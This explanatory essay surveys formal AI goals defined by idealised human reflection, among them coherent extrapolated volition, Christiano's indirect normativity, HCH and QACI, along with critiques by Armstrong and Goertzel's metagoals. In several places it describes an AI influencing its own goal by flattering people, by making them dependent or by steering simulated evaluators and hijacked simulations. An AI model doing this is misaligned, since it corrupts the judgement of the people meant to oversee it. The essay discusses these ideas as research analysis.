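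Meta relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, who are harder to target because a model usually knows nothing about the person rating it. The company also predicted two user reactions, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes, but used these predictions only for selecting training examples. Nie and colleagues call it an open question how to use such reactions well in reinforcement learning. Higher engagement could mean that the characters had become better company or that users had become more dependent on them, and a seven-day test gives users little time to regret the habit.

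## Formal goals defined by a hypothetical process of reflection

If a student who relies on an AI assistant to write code could think about it for a year, they might decide that they would rather have learned to program. The assistant could serve that considered judgement instead of the student's latest rating. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses a goal of this kind as a function of a possible world w:

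U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

A designer who could turn the right-hand side into a precise mathematical expression would have a formal goal. An AI can't change the value of a fixed expression, just as it can't change the thousandth digit of π, so it can only try to work out the value. In principle, this makes the learning process uninfluenceable. But reflection can have fixed-point problems of its own, and the AI's behaviour can affect the result if the people reflecting take that behaviour into account.

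### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should start by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. The essay begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is box B even though he decided on box A.

Other cases need more extrapolation. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

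For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where their extrapolated wishes agree.

The definition also applies to itself, because the AI must extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish. It first determines whether Fred wants a particular desire to count, and only then works out what his volition implies. But whether Fred wants that desire to count depends on the desires he has, including that one.

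Some wishes have no fixed point. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. Each outcome makes them want the other, as in the famine example. Yudkowsky calls this "muddle". If people's wishes are too muddled or unpredictable, the young AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

There can also be several fixed points. Yudkowsky intended this procedure as an "initial dynamic", which would determine what procedure people wanted and could then replace itself with that one. He acknowledges that different starting procedures might lead to different "self-consistent attractors". Suppose 60% of people want to make decisions by majority vote and 40% want to require unanimity. If they begin with majority voting, they will vote to keep it. If they begin with a unanimity rule, the 40% will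 block any change. Either rule would be kept once it was in place, so the programmers' choice of starting rule determines the result.

Yudkowsky saw this danger in rules that require compromise, because people would have to compromise on how to get rid of them. He therefore favoured a starting procedure that people could easily rewrite. If several endpoints remained, each the best by its own criterion, he would accept any that was a good place to live.

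The AI's own influence creates another loop, because the procedure predicts what people will come to value, but its output will be one of the main forces shaping their future. In 2004 Yudkowsky was still looking for an order of calculation that would prevent an infinite recursion.

One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge would check the procedure from outside, but could block moral progress as well as mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

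### A simulated person with an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky described the procedure in words and left the mathematics for later. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gave a precise specification. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding the right goal instead of stating the goal directly. Christiano didn't think the specification adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

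Christiano summarised the idea in *Formalizing value extrapolation*. The definition uses H, a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, and T, an idealised computer with unlimited power. It describes what would happen if H could use T for as long as necessary. The simulated person might first create pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues, then spend centuries on moral philosophy. Eventually the process outputs a number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible.

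The AI can influence the number because the people in the simulation may simulate the AI too and base the number on what it does. This lets them reward good behaviour, but it also makes the AI's goal depend on its own behaviour again. If they predict the AI's plan and give it the highest score to avoid a conflict with something so powerful, the AI can choose any plan and it will be the best one by the resulting standard.

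One commenter considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that the simulated people should finish their work without running the AI or taking any input from it, just as they should avoid running any other dangerous program. Christiano expected them to consider the AI's behaviour only once they were capable enough to do so safely, which leaves the loop in place and makes its safety depend on their judgement.

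The AI only has to reason about the likely result of this enormous calculation, not run it, just as people do when they predict that the process would condemn torture. But even that may be too difficult. A commenter imagined replacing the brain scans that define H with a cryptographic hash, a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the scans. An unlimited computer could still find them by trying every possibility, so the goal would be the same, and people would still expect it to condemn torture. But the AI could not work this out from the definition alone. A goal can therefore be precise without giving the AI any usable guidance.

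The simulated person may also change in ways the real one would regret.

- Christiano noted that they would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their views on the moral importance of hypothetical people.
- They might use the computer to give themselves endless pleasure and never finish the task.
- If their values are partly selfish, they might tell the AI to serve the people in the simulation instead of those outside it.
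- They might start a program that never stops. A time limit of, say, a million years would catch most accidents, but Christiano wanted them to be able to run calculations of any length, which rules out a fixed limit.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano later described a process of reflection that divides the work among many copies of a person. Posting as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano asks the reader to imagine a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. "HCH" stands for "humans consulting HCH", and the equation is

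HCH(q) = Hugh's answer to q when he can consult HCH.

The reaction map takes any machine M and returns the machine that answers as Hugh would if he could consult M. HCH is a fixed point of that map. Here a fixed point is a set of answers to every question, not a single number.

The equation may have more than one solution. Suppose Hugh has to answer two questions about a plan: "Is it safe?" and "Does it have a serious flaw?" He answers each by asking the machine the other and giving the opposite answer. The machine can consistently call the plan safe and free of serious flaws, or unsafe and seriously flawed, even if no one has looked at the plan.

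A limit on the number of levels makes the answer definite. The Hugh at the bottom has no machine, the next one consults him, and so on upwards. But the result now depends on what the Hugh at the bottom says:

| Bottom level: safe? flaw? | One level up | Two levels up |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | Yes, no | Yes, no |
| No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| No, no | Yes, yes | No, no |

In the first two rows, the other levels just pass on an unaided guess. In the third, the answers contradict each other in meaning at every level, and they reverse whenever the designer adds a level. The limit guarantees that there is an answer, but that answer may not be a fixed point.

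A better remedy is for Hugh to ask only questions that are simpler than the one he is answering. For instance, he might prove a theorem by asking for three smaller results and combining them, while the copies who receive those questions divide them further. If every chain of questions ends in one that Hugh can answer alone, there is only one solution. The drawback is that he has to know how to divide each problem into simpler ones.

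Christiano accepts that the solution isn't unique if the questions don't get simpler in this way. A commenter called cousin_it pointed out how bad some solutions could be. There might be a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same text as their own answer. A machine that replied to every question with that text would satisfy the equation, provided that Hugh consulted it each time. Christiano replied that people would have to rule out such a solution themselves, and shouldn't count on a method to find the right one.

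A depth limit also restricts how much the copies can achieve. cousin_it asked about a system with ten levels in which each person works for one day and can ask ten questions. The system would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or roughly three million years, but nobody would have more than a day to learn anything. Christiano guessed that it could start with no knowledge of calculus and discover general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass one another references to stored information. cousin_it was doubtful, because a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

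Nobody can build the ideal version, so Christiano suggested training a predictor P to predict what a person would answer after consulting P. This is easier to implement than having P predict the ideal HCH, but will generally produce worse predictions. It also turns the equation into a form of retraining, where the solution P reaches may depend on where it starts. Christiano was unsure whether such a system would keep to the person's judgement. A more cautious person is more likely to ensure that it does, but will find the system less useful.

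### A question and an answer from the past

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, uses a real person's working day as the basic step of reflection. Leake and Persson developed the mathematics at Orthogonal, a European research organisation. The plan works as follows:

1. Before the AI starts to act, a computer generates a large random file, the "question", and gives it to a person. The person spends a day with it and sends back another file, the "answer". The rest of the AI's code does nothing until the answer arrives.
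2. The goal refers to these two files as strings of bits. To find the question mathematically, it considers all the universes that a program could compute, giving more weight to simpler ones. Within each, it looks for a pair of programs, one that reads the file out of a state of the world and one that puts a different file in its place. It favours short, fast programs that leave the past as similar as possible.
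3. The goal replaces the random question with a meaningful one, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. It then asks what would have happened during the rest of the day.
4. It finds the answer in that altered future. To help identify it, the answer begins with a signature calculated from its own text and the new question. The signature alone takes up about 268 megabytes.
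5. It reads the answer as mathematics. In Leake and Persson's version, this gives every action a score between 0 and 1, and the AI takes the action that it expects to score highest.

One day is too short to work out what humanity should want, so the person can ask for more days. The answer from one day becomes the question for the next, and the same person starts again on the same morning, continuing the work from the file. They know nothing of the previous days except what the file contains. The chain ends when an answer starts with an agreed phrase meaning that the work is finished. A thousand repetitions would provide nearly three years of thought, and the person could also request many chains at once and compare their results.

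If A is the function that takes each day's file to the next, the chain runs q, A(q), A(A(q)) and so on. This avoids HCH's problem of several solutions, because each step depends only on the one before. But the chain may never finish. A file that the person passes on unchanged is a fixed point, where the work stalls without a result. Since the files have a fixed length, there are only finitely many possible files, so a chain with one definite answer at each step must either finish or start repeating.

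### What the AI could still influence

QACI prevents the AI's behaviour from affecting its goal through the person's experience of the AI. The real day is over before the AI acts, so the AI can't flatter the person, make them dependent or change their answer. It also has no reason to misjudge what they would have written, since its goal depends on the correct answer. The AI's behaviour could still affect its goal by three other routes.

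One is the search for the files. Someone might later create copies of the question inside a simulation so that the search finds those instead, and then decide what the "person" answers. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by choosing the matching states of the world that are closest in time, and by adding two further sets of data, one from before the question and one from after it, to identify the right place. They acknowledge that "hijacked" simulations remain a concern. If the AI could build such a simulation itself, its actions would again affect its goal.

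The people in the altered days may also try to predict what the AI will do with their answer. The file is random in the real interval, so anyone who opens a readable one can infer that they are in a counterfactual, and they know that an AI will use their answer. Their answer could therefore depend on the AI's behaviour, as in Christiano's version, even though the AI can't communicate with them.

Finally, the chain itself decides when it has finished. The agreed phrase shows only that somebody thought the work was complete.

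Leake and Persson also haven't settled how to combine the scores from different hypotheses about where the files are. They consider taking an average, or using a bargaining method that would make threats between the scoring functions harder. They assume an AI that will pursue whatever formal goal it receives, but building one is a separate unsolved problem. Today's language models learn their behaviour from text, examples and rewards, and nobody knows how to make one pursue an expression like this.

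In *Orthogonal*, the announcement of the organisation's founding, Leake called QACI its "foremost agenda" and expected significant progress within months to years. A commenter on the announcement regretted how little discussion the research had attracted. Orthogonal doesn't appear to have published newer work on QACI or announced the project's end. The proposal therefore remains an incomplete mathematical design, with no experiments to show whether any of it would work.

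### Standards that certify themselves

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2015 that many proposals of this kind share a weakness. They end the process of reflection when the resulting values are consistent and give no reason to change them further. This tests the values only by their own standards and not by the ones people started with, so a terrible set of values could pass as easily as a good one.

Errors make this worse, because they are more likely to end the process too early than too late. Armstrong's example is someone trying to reconcile respect for human cultures with respect for individual freedom. Balancing the two is difficult, but dropping one immediately makes their values consistent. After that, their remaining values would give them no reason to restore the one they dropped. Language models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare phrases in a similar way. Someone exploring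 a possible future might also become so attached to it that they overwrite their own objections.

Small errors add up under QACI's stopping rule. Suppose the person has a 0.1% chance each day of wrongly declaring the work finished. A chain that needs 1,000 days would then have only about a 37% chance of not stopping too early. Wrongly continuing for an extra day would do much less damage, because the person could correct the mistake the next day.

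Armstrong suggested reducing the errors, settling most of the values in advance, or learning to recognise and avoid bad endpoints. Commenters also suggested ideas such as running several processes in parallel or forbidding any solution that makes a person's values simpler. Parallel processes would help with random mistakes, but not with mistakes that every copy of the same person tends to make. A ban on simplification would protect the lost value in Armstrong's example, but also prejudices that people ought to give up. One commenter questioned whether values should converge at all, since the values of human societies never have.

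Another reply was that nobody had proposed self-consistency as the whole aim. It is a necessary condition that many possible goals fail, and a designer who wants a fixed point doesn't have to find it by repeated revision. This fairly describes Yudkowsky's essay, in which he also required the result to be a good place to live and considered a Last Judge. The reply answers the charge that consistency is supposed to be enough, but another test is still needed to tell good fixed points from bad ones. If that test comes from the same process of reflection, Armstrong's objection applies to it too. People today could supply the test instead, but they may reject improvements they don't yet understand.

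### Making each change smaller than the last

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes limiting how an AI's goals change rather than specifying where they should end up. Goertzel doubts that locking part of an advanced AI would work, because the rest of the system may find a way around the lock or persuade someone to remove it. The paper instead proposes giving the AI a "metagoal", a goal about how to manage its other goals.

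Let G(t) be the AI's goals at time t, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. The simplest metagoal requires

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)), where c is less than 1.

Each change must be at most c times the size of the previous one, where c is a fixed number below 1. If the first change has a size of 1 and c is 0.9, later changes can be at most 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and the total of all the changes can't exceed 10. If c is 0.5, the total can't exceed 2.

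Goertzel connects this with Banach's theorem by describing the whole system, including its memory and goals, as a probability distribution that changes over time. If the map from one period's distribution to the next is a contraction, the system approaches a single stable distribution. The AI's goals still fluctuate slightly, because new experiences keep disturbing them while the metagoal reduces the changes.

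The metagoal alone doesn't make that map a contraction. The theorem requires any two starting points to move closer together, whereas the metagoal compares successive steps along a single path. Suppose a number represents the AI's goal. One AI could start at 0 and move up by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on towards 10, while another moved down by the same amounts towards −10. Both would satisfy the metagoal in the limiting case but end up far apart. Goertzel argues that the map may be contractive on average, but acknowledges that he only sketches the proofs.

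Other versions let both the metagoal and the measure of difference change, or aim for goals that keep evolving at a moderate pace. For some of these, Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. Neither theorem provides a way to reach the fixed point, so Goertzel suggests searching for an approximate one with the help of machine learning, and argues that an AI able to do this would need to understand itself well.

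Goertzel links this kind of metagoal to coherent extrapolated volition, since both involve repeated revision towards a consistent set of values. But the metagoal addresses only stability. An AI that started with a bad goal could satisfy the metagoal by hardly changing, and one that was slowly correcting a serious mistake might have to stop before it had finished.

### Whether any goal can go with any intelligence

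According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. One argument against it is that a very capable AI could not keep some goals that refer to the machinery it uses to think. Suppose an AI wants to hold a particular false belief about the world. As it becomes more intelligent, its beliefs should become more accurate, so at some point it must give up either the accuracy or the goal.

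An obvious solution is for the AI to build a second, more intelligent system to keep the first one mistaken. The second system can understand the world accurately, because the goal concerns only the first system's beliefs. A defender of the argument replied that this creates a longer loop if the second system learns what to do by extrapolating the first one's wishes, since each system's goal then refers to the other. The critic answered that any agent acting in the world has some loop of this kind, and that it doesn't limit how intelligent the agent can be.

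The second system seems to answer the example. It can be as intelligent as necessary while it pursues the original aim, so the argument rules out only goals that require the system doing the thinking to think badly. Coherent extrapolated volition and QACI don't require that, because they refer to what people would decide, and an AI that understood those people better could better pursue either goal.
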